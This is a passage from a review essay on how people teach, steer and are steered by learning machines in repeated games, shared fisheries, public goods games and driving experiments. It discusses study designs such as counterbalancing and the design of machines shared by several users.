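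The two robot conditions differed only in whether the program stated its plans. When it did, the number of cooperating pairs came close to the number among pairs of people who talked. In the Block Game, 9 of 12 people settled on the most profitable way of taking turns when the robot stated its plans, compared with 7 of 12 pairs of people who talked. Comments such as praise or complaints added almost nothing. The robot ignored what people said to it, so words could influence only the person.

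### What a person loses when the machine can teach

A person teaching a machine that only responds to them can judge their teaching by their own results. If the machine is also steering them, their payoff may improve only because they are learning what its rule rewards. In Chasnov and colleagues' third experiment, people made the bar on the screen as small as the machine's rule allowed, but nothing they saw would have shown them that a different rule could have made it smaller.

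To regain the lead, the person would have had to stop making the best response. Suppose the machine has reached L = 5/11 and the person holds h at 0.2 whatever the machine does. The person's cost first rises from 0.096 to 0.112. The machine now does best by copying the person, so its updates gradually move L back toward 1, and the person's cost falls toward 0.080. With the machine's actual update rule, this strategic teaching would bring the person's cost below 0.096 only after about eight updates, and the person would need about 20 to make up for the earlier losses, but the experiment had ten. Participants also didn't know either cost function, so they could not have worked out that they should hold h at 0.2.

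In a prisoner's dilemma, the person has a simpler defence, which is to always play tit-for-tat. The machine can't steer them, because nothing it does will change their rule, and if it is patient enough, it does best by cooperating. But a person who sticks to the rule can't use what they learn about the machine, such as how to end a cycle of retaliation.

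## Earlier partners and the order in which people meet them

Most people let their experience with one partner affect how they play with the next, unlike a person who plays tit-for-tat with everyone. Someone who has just spent fifty rounds with a machine that kept defecting may be less willing to cooperate with the next machine, even if it would have responded to a little trust.

There is little direct evidence on whether the order in which people meet learning agents affects how they try to get them to cooperate. No published experiment seems to have varied that order and sorted people's approaches into forcing, trusting and signalling, or anything similar. Those three categories don't come from any study. The closest experiments mostly used human partners, or machines that did not learn during play.

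### Beliefs, skill and habit

An earlier partner can change what a person believes about partners in general. Suppose responsive machines play grim trigger, stubborn machines always defect, and a person must choose one of these two strategies. The person initially thinks half of all machines are responsive, as if they had already met one of each kind. Their estimate falls to one third after they meet one stubborn machine, and to one eighth after six in a row.

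Whether this should change their behaviour depends on how long the games last. With the standard payoffs and a continuation probability of 0.6, cooperating first is worthwhile only if at least half of machines are responsive, so meeting one stubborn machine is enough to make the person stop cooperating first. At 0.8, it is worthwhile if at least one machine in seven is responsive, so the person should keep trying until they have met six stubborn ones in a row.

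People seem to apply a general belief about partners to individual ones. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Rare*, participants played ten rounds with each of 20 partners that followed fixed rules. Some partners played tit-for-tat and the rest were defectors. Participants cooperated with the tit-for-tat partners 58% of the time when 80% of partners played tit-for-tat, and 48.5% of the time when 20% did.

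People can also learn a skill from an earlier partner. Someone who has learned to take turns, for example, can propose it sooner and recognise it faster when another player does. But a skill that works with one partner can fail with another. Flooding the market works against a program that plays its best response, but it hurts both sides when the program imitates.

The last possibility is habit, a rule of thumb that a person keeps using without checking whether it still works. *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* (Arechar, Kouchaki and Rand, 2018) describes an earlier experiment by Peysakhovich and Rand that fits this explanation. People who had played repeated games that favoured cooperation later gave away more money in a dictator game, where giving earns nothing, than people whose games had favoured defection. The people who kept rejecting low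 offers after they finished training an AI may have formed a similar habit.

All three can produce the same opening move, so they are hard to tell apart. A person who learns that the next machine is a different kind should drop their belief about the last one, but may keep the habit they formed with it.

### How to separate order from practice

Suppose every participant in an experiment plays a stubborn machine and then a responsive one, and cooperation rises from 20% to 55%. The rise combines the effect of the difference between the machines with the effects of practice and any wariness the stubborn machine caused.

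Researchers can deal with this by counterbalancing, which means randomly assigning half of the participants to the reverse order. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| Order | Cooperation with the stubborn machine | Cooperation with the responsive machine |
|---|---|---|
| Stubborn, then responsive | 20% | 55% |
| Responsive, then stubborn | 35% | 60% |

People cooperate 15 points more with the stubborn machine when they meet it second, but 5 points less with the responsive machine when they meet that one second. If practice has the same effect with both machines, it can't explain this 20-point difference. The difference is the order effect, which is how much more people cooperate after a responsive machine than after a stubborn one.

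The design doesn't show which machine caused the difference. Practice might add 5 points, with the responsive machine adding 10 more and the stubborn one taking 10 away. Or practice might add 15, with the stubborn machine taking 20 away and the responsive one having no effect. To tell these apart, the study would need another group that practises without a partner who could leave an impression.

A simpler design gives everyone the same second partner and varies only the first. Everyone has then played the same number of games, so a difference in the second game must come from the first partner. This shows whether an earlier partner matters, but not what would happen if the order were reversed.

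### People who had learned to take turns

*Learning, Teaching, and Turn Taking in the Repeated Assignment Game* (Cason, Lau and Mui, 2012) provides the most detailed evidence on skill. In each round, two human players chose between a good fishing spot and a bad one. If they chose different spots, each got the whole catch at their own spot, and if they chose the same spot, they split the catch there.

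| Points per round | Low conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the good spot | 49 each | 60 each |
| One at each spot | 98 and 42 | 120 and 20 |
| Both at the bad spot | 21 each | 10 each |
| Average from taking turns | 70 each | 70 each |

A player scores more at the good spot whatever the other does, so two selfish players both go there every round. They would do better by taking turns, but one of them has to go to the bad spot first. If the other doesn't return the favour, the first player loses 7 points in the low-conflict game and 40 in the high-conflict game. Taking turns gains each player 21 points a round under low conflict but only 10 under high conflict, so making up that loss takes less than one round of turn-taking under low conflict and four rounds under high conflict.

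The researchers ran 12 sessions with 192 students at the University of Hong Kong, half in each treatment. Each student played seven supergames, each with a new partner. After every round, the supergame continued with probability 0.9, and supergames lasted about ten rounds on average. Both treatments ran side by side in every session, so their supergames had the same lengths.

In supergames of more than four rounds, 40% of low-conflict pairs took turns, compared with 19% of high-conflict pairs. The low-conflict rate rose from 18% in the first supergame to 52% in the last two, and the high-conflict rate rose from 4% to 24%. The difference between the treatments disappeared when both players had taken turns successfully with an earlier partner.

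| Players in the pair with experience of turn-taking | Low conflict: pairs that took turns | High conflict: pairs that took turns |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 7% |
| One | 28% | 24% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

Experienced players were also more often the teachers. Cason and colleagues defined the teacher as the player who first began alternating between the spots or, if both began together, the one who started at the bad spot. They could identify a teacher in 141 of the 145 pairs that took turns. Only one player had experience in 42 of those pairs, and that player was the teacher in 29 of the 42 (69%).

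Most learners quickly learned to take turns. Typically, one player went to the bad spot in the first round and the other did so in the second. In one low-conflict pair, however, an experienced player alternated for 11 rounds while the partner stayed at the good spot. The partner began taking turns only after the experienced player had apparently given up. The experienced player lost about 40 points over those 11 rounds, which two rounds of turn-taking would recover. Under high conflict, a player who persisted as long would have lost at least 200 points and needed 20 rounds or more to recover them.

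People did not always learn from experience when to stop teaching. Given what successful and unsuccessful teachers earned, teaching under low conflict was worthwhile if it worked at least 4% of the time, and it worked 48% of the time. Under high conflict, it had to work at least 51% of the time to be worthwhile, but it worked only 32% of the time.

The number of earlier supergames made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for experience of turn-taking, so general practice doesn't explain these results. Selection might explain them, because the researchers did not assign that experience, and a person willing to go to the bad spot first is more likely both to succeed early and to teach later. The study shows that players with experience of turn-taking teach more, but it is weaker evidence that the experience made them do so. A referee suggested a better test in which some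 players would start with the low-conflict game and move on to the high-conflict one, while others would play the high-conflict game throughout. The researchers left this test for future work.

This skill might also fail with a learning agent. The human learners took a partner's alternation as a proposal to take turns. A Q-learner whose partner alternates no matter what would find the good spot worth more in every round, 49 points instead of 42 or 98 instead of 21. It would learn to take turns only if the person stopped going to the bad spot whenever the learner missed its own turn there. If that punishment were permanent, it would work for a learner with a suitable memory and a discount factor of at least 1/7 under low conflict, or 2/3 under high conflict.

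### How experience changes beliefs

Gill and Rosokha (2022), in *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, directly measured participants' beliefs about each other's strategies. Each of the 394 participants played 25 supergames with other people, changing partners at random. The continuation probability was 0.75, and mutual cooperation earned 32, 40 or 48 points, depending on the group. Before each supergame, participants chose one of ten complete strategies, such as tit-for-tat or always defecting, and a computer carried it out. In the first and last supergames, they also estimated how many others had chosen each strategy, and earned more for accuracy.

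People who expected more cooperation cooperated more even before they had met a partner. Experience then changed their behaviour. They were 8 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their last partner had done so, and 0.7 points more likely for each extra round in their last supergame. These figures control for their initial beliefs and their own first choice.

People also expected about 8 points more cooperation in the final supergame if their first 24 partners had chosen strategies that were 10 points more cooperative on average. Partners were matched at random, so this is better evidence that they caused the difference than the turn-taking study provides. It is still imperfect because people in the same session influenced one another over time.

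The first move with a new partner is a natural place to look for the effects of earlier partners. Fudenberg uses a reinforcement learning model to try to predict cooperation in laboratory sessions. In the model, experience changes only the probability of cooperating in that first round.

The effect of experience also depended on how trusting people were. Trust scores from a personality questionnaire, which participants filled in before playing, did not predict their actions or beliefs in the first supergame. Over the later supergames, however, people who scored one standard deviation higher cooperated about 2 percentage points more. Gill and Rosokha traced this to how people reacted to cooperative and uncooperative partners. The table, calculated from their estimates, shows how a partner who was 40 points more or less cooperative than the median changed a person's cooperation in the next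 supergame.

| Person's trust score | After an uncooperative partner | After a cooperative partner |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation above average | −1.1 points | +2.9 points |
| Average | −3.3 points | +1.9 points |
| One standard deviation below average | −5.4 points | +0.9 points |

An equal mix of good and bad partners made trusting people more cooperative, because they learned more from the good ones, and made distrustful people less cooperative. Each change was small, but in simulations, groups of only trusting players became highly cooperative, while groups of distrustful players ended up cooperating little.

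If people react to machines in the same way, meeting a stubborn machine first would do the most damage among people with low trust. But the study can't show how experience affects teaching, because nobody could change strategy during a supergame.

### When the conditions change between partners

Arechar and colleagues reversed the order of games instead of partners. Their 168 participants played prisoner's dilemmas with other people, with payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0. Each session included long games, which had a continuation probability of 7/8 and lasted eight rounds on average, and short games, which had a probability of 1/8 and mostly ended after one round. Half of the sessions started with the long games and half with the short ones. With these payoffs, grim trigger can support cooperation only when the continuation probability is at least 1/4.

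People who moved from short games to long ones adjusted at once. Their cooperation rose from 18% in the last round of the short games to 55% in the first round of the long ones. People who moved the other way adjusted more slowly, with cooperation falling only from 48% to 40% at first, then declining as they played more short games. This looks like a cooperative habit wearing off. People who started with the short games also cooperated at first, so the habit may come from everyday life rather than from the long games.

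The order of the games had no clear effect on how much people cooperated in the long games, but those who had played short games first were more likely to use tit-for-tat and less likely to use grim trigger. Arechar and colleagues suggest that these people had seen how much people lose when cooperation fails, or that a defection made them less angry because they had recently defected so often themselves. This would matter for a learning agent that explores, because a grim trigger player never cooperates again after even one stray defection.

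Bruin, Dekker and Groot (2019), in *Dynamic influences on cooperation in a social dilemma*, ran a further experiment with human partners that varied how stable people's first relationships were. They randomly assigned participants to start with either a single partner or a series of different ones. Later in the experiment, participants again had either one partner or a series, so that all four combinations occurred. Players could chat, and the researchers measured cooperation mainly by players' earnings.

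Starting with a single partner led people to cooperate more, and this carried over to later partners, even when those partners kept changing. The advantage faded when people played a harder version of the game with unfamiliar partners. Bruin and colleagues also report that people who had started with changing partners were more likely to mistake a failed attempt to cooperate for selfishness. They might therefore give up early on a learning agent that was only exploring.

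### Earlier machine partners

Hafızoğlu and Sen (2018), in *The Effects of Past Experience on Trust in Repeated Human-Agent Teamwork*, gave people two machine partners in turn. In each of five rounds, a person and a program had to transcribe between 6 and 14 words in total, and each chose how many to do without knowing the other's choice. Players lost 1 point for each word they transcribed. If the team did enough words, the two players equally split 1.75 points for each word required. Otherwise, the team earned nothing. Each player had an incentive to leave work to the other but, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, a player whose partner did half the work did best by doing the other half.

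Of the 200 people analyzed, 98 first played with a trustworthy program that did half of the words and added one more after each failure. The other 102 started with an untrustworthy program that did less than half at least once, and was more likely to cut its share if the person had done extra. Everyone then played with the same second program, which started with half, then predicted how many words the person would do next and did the rest. The researchers had trained it on data from other players, so it adapted its choices to each person but did not learn a new rule during play.

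| With the second program | After a trustworthy program | After an untrustworthy program |
|---|---|---|
| Trust after the first round, out of 5 | 4.33 | 4.11 |
| Person's share of the work, round 2 | 53% | 59% |
| Person's share of the work, round 5 | 52% | 58% |
| Words beyond what the task required | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Person's total earnings | 14.5 | 10.6 |

The difference in trust shrank as people got to know the second program, but the difference in work did not. The program probably helped to maintain the difference in work, because when wary people did more than half the work, it predicted that they would do so again and did less itself. The result for round 2 is the clearest sign of the earlier partner's influence, because by then both groups had seen the second program do exactly half.

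Distrust made people contribute more here because they feared the team would fail. In a prisoner's dilemma, distrust would more likely make them defect, so the effect may differ in size and direction. Hafızoğlu and Sen also never reversed the order of the partners.

Cogoni, Fiuza and colleagues (2023), in *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma*, did vary the order of two machine partners, but the machines differed only in name. The 41 men in the analysis played 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a supposed person, then 30 each with a "computer" and a "roulette". Half met the computer before the roulette. All three partners were the same fixed-rule program, which received the participant's move before choosing its own. It usually cooperated when the participant cooperated and almost always defected when he defected.

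Overall cooperation did not differ significantly between the two orders. People cooperated significantly more with the computer than with the roulette only when they met the roulette first. This might suggest that a random-seeming partner makes a computer look more responsive, but the averages also fit the simpler explanation that people cooperated more with practice. They cooperated with both the computer and the roulette in about 1.4 more rounds when that partner came last than when it came second. With so few participants, though, the study could easily have missed a modest order effect.

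Meeting a tough machine can also change how people want their own machines to behave. In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) asked people to set the tactics of a program that would negotiate for them. Participants then negotiated once with what they believed was another person's program, and could change their settings before sending their own program out. Those who had faced a tough negotiator became much more willing to let their program lie and manipulate emotions. Mell and colleagues suggest that a bad experience may introduce people to new tactics, make them want to retaliate or give them a darker view of negotiation. Playing with bots could also affect how people later play with each other, as Anwar and Georgalos note, citing Harrell and Traeger.

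Unlike these machines, the programs in the market experiment by Dürsch and colleagues learned during play, and many people played the game more than once. The researchers counted players as experimenting if their output varied at least twice as much in the first ten rounds as in the other 30. Against the trial-and-error program, 44% of first-time players experimented, compared with 19% of repeat players. The share also fell against fictitious play, from 41% to 24%, but rose against reinforcement learning, from 25% to 33%. Dürsch and colleagues suggest that the reinforcement learning program looked erratic and took people longer to understand.

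Repeat players also led more often against best response and tried cooperating more often with the imitator. These changes suggest that people brought back skills suited to a particular program. But the researchers did not vary the order in which people met different programs, so the experiment can't show how what people learn from one kind of program affects what they try with another.

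## Teaching machines that share a resource

Users of a shared resource often can't tell who caused a bad round, which is clear when one person plays one machine. A fish stock, for example, may shrink because of one user's greed, another's retaliation or a poor breeding season. A person also can't easily punish one machine alone, because over-harvesting leaves fewer fish for everybody. Most of the machines in the experiments below followed fixed rules, so the studies mainly show how machines influence people who share a resource.

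### Four boats and one fish stock

Suppose a person and three machines each run a fishing boat in a bay that can hold 1,000 tonnes of fish. Each season, every boat takes either 5% or 10% of the stock, and the remaining stock then grows by a quarter, up to 1,000 tonnes. If all four boats take 5% when the bay is full, they catch 50 tonnes each, and the 800 tonnes they leave grow back to 1,000.

If one boat takes 10%, it catches an extra 50 tonnes. The stock then recovers only to 937.5 tonnes, so a 5% share falls from 50 tonnes to 46.9. The stock stays at that lower level if every boat takes 5% from then on, so each boat loses about 3.1 tonnes in every later season, and the boat that overfished bears only a quarter of the total loss. An owner of all four boats would forgo the extra catch with a discount factor of 0.8 or more, but the owner of a single boat would need a discount factor of at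 least 0.94. Between these two values, the owners of single boats face a social dilemma.

Now suppose machine A takes 10% in the first season and the person takes 10% in the second to punish it. The rest of the time, every boat takes 5%.

| Season | Stock (tonnes) | Machine A's catch | Person's catch | Catch of each other machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 937.5 | 46.9 | 93.8 | 46.9 |
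| 3 | 878.9 | 43.9 | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| 3, if the person had not punished | 937.5 | 46.9 | 46.9 | 46.9 |

The punishment reduces machine A's catch by about 2.9 tonnes a season, or 6%, and reduces the other two machines' catches by the same amount. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, one round of tit-for-tat takes away all 3 points a cooperating machine would have earned. The person also gains 46.9 tonnes by punishing, which makes the punishment look like greed. Machine A's catch does not fall until season 3, after the machine has already gone back to 5%, so a learner that remembers only its own last move would link the smaller catch to restraint.

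Without punishment, a single over-harvest is unprofitable for a machine whose discount factor is above 0.94. If the person punishes alone, this threshold falls only slightly, to about 0.90. If all three other boats punish, it falls to 0.83, but the stock also shrinks to 762 tonnes.

A good example also has less influence in a group. Suppose each machine copies the average share that the other three boats took the season before. The machines start at 10% and the person always takes 5%. Each machine copies the other two machines as well as the person, so the gap between their share and the person's shrinks by only a third each season. The machines learn restraint, but by then the stock has fallen to about 550 tonnes. If there were only one machine and the shares were doubled, so that the person took 10% and the machine started at 20%, the machine would match the person in the second season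 and the stock would settle at 875 tonnes.

Natural variation makes it even harder to tell who did what. If all four boats each take 5% but the fish grow by 17% instead of 25%, the next season starts with 936 tonnes, almost the same as when one boat over-harvests in a normal year. A machine that retaliated whenever the stock fell would sometimes punish people for a drop caused by the weather.

### Learning how the resource behaves

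People have trouble sustaining a shared resource even when their partners are ready to cooperate. In *How experience affects sustainable behavior when sharing a common pool resource* (2026), 351 people each played three resource games in a row with three computer partners. The partners jointly played tit-for-tat and did not learn. One experiment paid participants in money and the other in raffle tickets.

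Most people did better by the third game, but only 9.12%, about 32 people, found a sustainable strategy that earned more than short-term over-harvesting. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Individuals struggle to learn to sustain a common pool resource*, sustaining the resource would have maximised every player's long-term gains, so the others failed even though the players' long-term interests didn't conflict.

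Earlier studies found that people harvest less sustainably as such games are repeated, possibly because they retaliate against a few greedy users or because they never work out how the resource responds to their harvests. The new experiments removed the greedy users, and most people still failed. The researchers attribute this partly to difficulty in learning how the resource and the partners behaved. This is good evidence that willing partners aren't enough, though greedy ones could still make the problem worse.

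Partners that reciprocate may even make the resource harder to understand. In *Social dynamics interfere with learning how to manage resources* (2026), a study of 320 people, those in the three main groups played a four-player game with computer partners that all harvested sustainably, all harvested unsustainably or all cooperated conditionally. They then managed a resource alone, which tested what they had learned about it. People who had played with sustainable or unsustainable partners did better in the solo game than people with no experience, but those who had played with conditional cooperators did not. People who had practised alone did better than all three groups.

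A likely explanation is that when partners always harvest the same way, the participant's own harvest is the main thing that varies. If the partners react, every change in the stock combines the effects of regrowth, the participant's harvest and the partners' responses to earlier harvests. The lack of improvement is weaker evidence than a direct difference between the groups would be, and the solo game tested what participants knew about the resource, not how they treated partners. Still, tit-for-tat seems to have a drawback as a teaching partner that two-player games don't reveal. It might help to let people practise alone with the resource before they share it.

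People can sometimes avoid the problem with a simple rule. In Cason and colleagues' game, the students who took turns at the good fishing spot did not need to understand how a fish stock changes, because past catches did not affect later ones.

### Machines that always contribute, obey or copy

Hintze and Adami (2024) simulated all the players in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, although a Michigan State University news item about the paper describes AI agents joining "human players" in a public goods game.

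In Hintze and Adami's game, each of five players either keeps 1 unit or puts it into a common pot. The pot is multiplied by a factor r and shared equally among all five. A player who contributes gets back r/5 of their own unit, so they lose by contributing unless r is at least 5, but the group gains whenever r is above 1. The simulation had 1,024 players, each with its own probability of contributing, and the strategies of successful players spread over 10,000 generations. They replaced some of each player's neighbours with AI agents and compared three policies.

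Under the first policy, the agents always contributed. This made the pot larger but did not change the players' incentives, and they still needed the same r before they started contributing. Under the second, each player controlled the agents around it. Players set the agents to contribute and kept their own units, much as people in Karpus and colleagues' experiments exploited a cooperative AI. Under the third, the agents copied the player, and players began to contribute at a lower r:

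r ≥ (k + 1)/(ρk + 1)

Here k is the number of other members in the group and ρ is the share of them that are copying agents. If two of the four others are agents (k = 4, ρ = 1/2), a player who contributes 1 unit raises the total by 3, because both agents copy the contribution. Each unit returns r/5 to the player, so the player gets back at least the 1 unit contributed once r reaches 5/3.

Copying works because it makes the player's own choice matter more, but this is unusually easy in the model because only one player's payoff counts in each game and the agents copy that player perfectly. In a real group with several people, an agent would have to decide whom to copy. Suppose three people share a pot with two agents, and each agent contributes the average of what the people contribute. When one person contributes a unit, the agents add only 2/3 of a unit in total, so that person gains by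 contributing only if r is at least 3.

Mutzner and colleagues tested similar policies with 236 people. Each group of three people and one program with a fixed rule played ten rounds, and every player received 100 tokens per round. The game multiplied contributions by 1.5 and split them four ways. Depending on the group, the program contributed all its tokens, contributed none or matched the previous round's average. The program's rule made little or no difference to how much people contributed.

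The result is consistent with how little the program could change a participant's return. A token put into the pot returned 0.375 tokens to the person who gave it. The matching program later added about a third of a token in response, which raised the return only to about 0.5. Participants also saw only combined results, so they could not easily tell what kind of program they had. The study could have missed modest differences between the three rules, but it suggests that a single well-behaved machine has little influence on a group that sees only totals.

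### Roads and the habit of giving way

Road space is also a shared resource, and drivers often manage it through small favours. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, tested what happens to those favours when cars take over some of the driving. They had 150 pairs of people drive small robot cars over the internet in ten rounds of what was in effect a game of chicken. The two cars approached each other on a single-lane road, and each driver earned up to $1.50 a round for reaching the other end quickly. Leaving the road to let the other car pass cut a car's speed by 75%.

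Some cars braked automatically before a collision, some steered off the road at the last moment and some did both. These systems followed fixed rules. Half of the pairs in the main experiment could also send the messages "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table shows the share of rounds in which one driver gave way as part of taking turns.

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
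| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic braking slowed the cars and gave people time to make room. Without messages, it raised the share of rounds in which exactly one driver gave way from 34.6% to 48.6%. Automatic steering lowered that share to 4.7%. Driving straight no longer risked a head-on crash, so people drove faster and left the swerving to the system. They also had less time to exchange messages.

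Even without turn-taking, these drivers earned more with automatic steering than drivers in any other condition, including those who took turns. The results for cars with both systems are better evidence of harm. Because these cars stopped automatically and swerved slowly, pairs could have earned the most by taking turns, but few did, even when they could send messages.

The effect also persisted after automatic steering was removed. In a further experiment, 15 pairs drove five rounds with automatic steering and then five without it, and they did not give way significantly more often in the second five. Five rounds may be too few for a new habit to form, but pairs who gained automatic steering halfway through changed their driving quickly.

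The study shows how automation can remove the means of teaching. A driver can reward or punish the other only by affecting the other's journey, and with automatic steering, drivers affected each other's journeys much less. Both drivers in each pair were people, so the study doesn't show anyone teaching a machine.

People can force a self-driving car to yield if it always avoids conflict. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) had people share a virtual one-lane bridge with a self-driving car for 20 rounds. The car that started closer had the right of way. In the control group, a cautious self-driving car backed off the bridge whenever the person drove onto it. Of the 18 people in that group, 16 took advantage of this at least once, and all 16 did it again.

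For the other group, the researchers computed a punishment that maximised the car's payoff while keeping the person's payoff at or below a cap, assuming that the person responded in the way that earned them the most. With a cap of 2 cents, the car drove onto the bridge and blocked it for about 18 seconds. It did this in the round after a person had pushed it back, and returned to normal driving once the person respected the right of way. The car also honked when the person pushed it and throughout the punishment.

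A person gained about 2 cents by pushing the car back, while a punished round paid at most 2 cents of a possible 13. Of the 31 people in this group who pushed the car back at least once, 14 never did it again, a statistically significant difference from the control group, but the other 17 did. The researchers did not test the horn separately, so it may have contributed. In this experiment the car used force on people and followed a fixed rule.

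On a real bridge, a car that punishes a driver by blocking the road for 18 seconds also holds up everyone behind that driver. The car may also never meet that driver again. The experiment avoided both problems by pairing one person with one car for 20 rounds.

Language-model agents can create another problem, because copies of the same model tend to react alike. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had groups choose between two identical roads. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers on that road, so an even split gave everyone 60 minutes. When 50 GPT agents got a daily tip naming the emptier road, their trips averaged 64 minutes. When the tip came with a warning that many drivers would probably follow it, about 96% of the agents crowded onto one road, and the average rose to 95 minutes.

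An agent could have saved 69 minutes if it alone had switched roads. The agents' weights were fixed, but each prompt included the agent's own travel times from the last five days. None of the ten groups escaped the pattern in 100 rounds, even with this information. People who shared the roads with such agents increasingly took the road the agents avoided. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44.

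This example shows how unequal journey times can become when people adapt to machines that don't adapt to them. The people with short journeys had no reason to correct the agents. The situation isn't a true social dilemma, though, because no driver can gain by leaving an even split.

### Designing machines for several users

A machine that shares a resource should let people see how it responds to them. Few of the 351 people sustained their resource, partly because they had difficulty understanding their partners. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) provide more direct evidence that visibility helps. They trained a program to play a cooking game with a partner, with bonuses or penalties for behaviours such as delivering dishes. The weights on these bonuses and penalties varied at random during training, so the program learned to adapt its behaviour to them. A person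 could then encourage or discourage each behaviour with a simple setting.

In their second experiment, 116 people played with three versions of a program: one whose settings they chose, one whose settings they could see but not change, and one whose settings were hidden. At the same score, people found the program more predictable when they could see its settings. Being able to change the settings didn't make it more predictable, but people found it more effective and enjoyable, and they minded more if it seemed to ignore its settings. The program did not learn during play, and it always had the same goal as the person. With a shared resource, a display should also show how others will respond. In Isa and colleagues' experiment, a display based on the assumption that the machine would stay where it was moved people toward the selfish equilibrium.

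The machine also needs a record of who did what, so that its response doesn't affect everyone. In the four-boat example, suppose machine A had to stay in port for two seasons after over-harvesting. It would then no longer gain from a single over-harvest once its discount factor reached about 0.62, compared with 0.90 when the person punished it by over-harvesting. The stock would be back at 1,000 tonnes by season 4, and the punishment wouldn't harm the other boats.

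Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, found that a similar approach worked with people. They used reinforcement learning to design a program that allocated resources to several players, who could return some with interest or keep everything. The program was more generous when resources were plentiful and temporarily gave less to players who had kept too much. People gained more overall than under simpler allocation rules, including one based on conditional cooperation. Unlike an ordinary user of a road or fishery, this program controlled how the resource was allocated.

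Responses should come within a few rounds. Cooper and colleagues' car retaliated in the very next round, and nearly half of those who had pushed it back stopped after one punishment. Delay would be especially confusing when the stock is changing, because other causes could affect it in the meantime. But many copies of one machine should not all respond in the same way. Ezaki and colleagues found that in groups of 20 agents, journeys averaged 71 minutes when every agent received only the previous day's travel times and 95 minutes when every agent received the warning. When 5 agents received the warning and 15 received the travel times, the average was 65 minutes.

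Finally, a machine needs limits on what one user can teach it at the expense of others. In Hintze and Adami's simulation, players with unrestricted control made the agents contribute while keeping their own money. According to *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs* (2019), one player has less control in a larger group, but players can overcome this by forming alliances. The theoretical analysis in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas* (2014) found that generous alliances raise everyone's welfare, while larger extortionate alliances can force even more unequal terms on the rest. A limit on each user's influence would therefore be easy to evade if one owner could operate many boats.

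### Punishing an uncooperative learning rule

Designers could instead make their machines retaliate against other machines that learn selfishly. In a 2020 working draft, *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, Clifton and Riché propose a method called learning tit-for-tat. The owners of two learning agents first agree on a measure of their joint welfare, such as the sum of both rewards. Each agent learns to maximise that measure and checks whether the other is doing the same.

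To do this, the agent predicts how its partner's behaviour would develop under the agreed learning rule. It also fits a second model to the partner's actual moves, without assuming that the partner follows the rule. If the second model fits recent moves clearly better, the agent switches for a while to a strategy trained to lower the partner's reward. Ideally, the result is a learning equilibrium, in which neither owner can gain by using a different learning rule.

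In simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, two of these agents learned to cooperate, but when one played an ordinary selfish learner, both ended up defecting. The punishment is meant to give the selfish learner's owner a reason to choose a better learning rule, although it did not teach the learner itself to cooperate. Punishing also hurt the agent that imposed it, which received a very low payoff in a second game.

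The method would be hard to use with people. A person who defects for two rounds to teach a machine breaks the agreed rule and could look like an enemy. Even among programs, an agent could mistake a different but equally good route to a shared goal for defection, and the researchers had to adjust the training to prevent this. They also left open what happens with more than two agents, or when owners misreport what they want. In a fishery, lowering one boat's catch by shrinking the stock would punish every boat.

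### When users want to teach different things

All these methods assume that being teachable is good for a machine's users as a group, which is doubtful when their interests conflict. Suppose the three machines in the bay learn to hold back whenever the stock is falling, and the person knows this and takes 10% every season. With a discount factor of 0.9, the person's catch is worth 640 tonnes and each machine's is worth 320. If all four boats had taken 5%, each boat's catch would have been worth 500. The person gains from the machines' restraint, but the owners of the other boats lose more, and the total value falls from 2,000 to 1,600 tonnes.

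People have used this kind of influence in Dürsch and colleagues' market game and on the one-lane bridge. If several people teach the same machine, the one who can hold out longest may have the most influence, whether or not their demands are fair. Someone who has large savings and can wait longer for a return can give up more income to teach the machine than someone who depends on this season's catch.

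Users could instead agree on a fixed rule, such as 5% per boat. Nobody could then teach a machine to accept less than its share. But a bad fixed rule can last, as the cautious car's did, and a good one may stop working when the fish grow more slowly. The punishing car also followed a fixed rule, but its rule responded to how each driver behaved.

People could still teach such a machine things that affect only themselves. A boat owner might teach the boat which route to take or when to return to port, but changing its share of the catch would need the other owners' agreement. None of these studies tested that division of control, and it would be difficult to apply where private choices affect other people, as a choice of route does on a crowded road.
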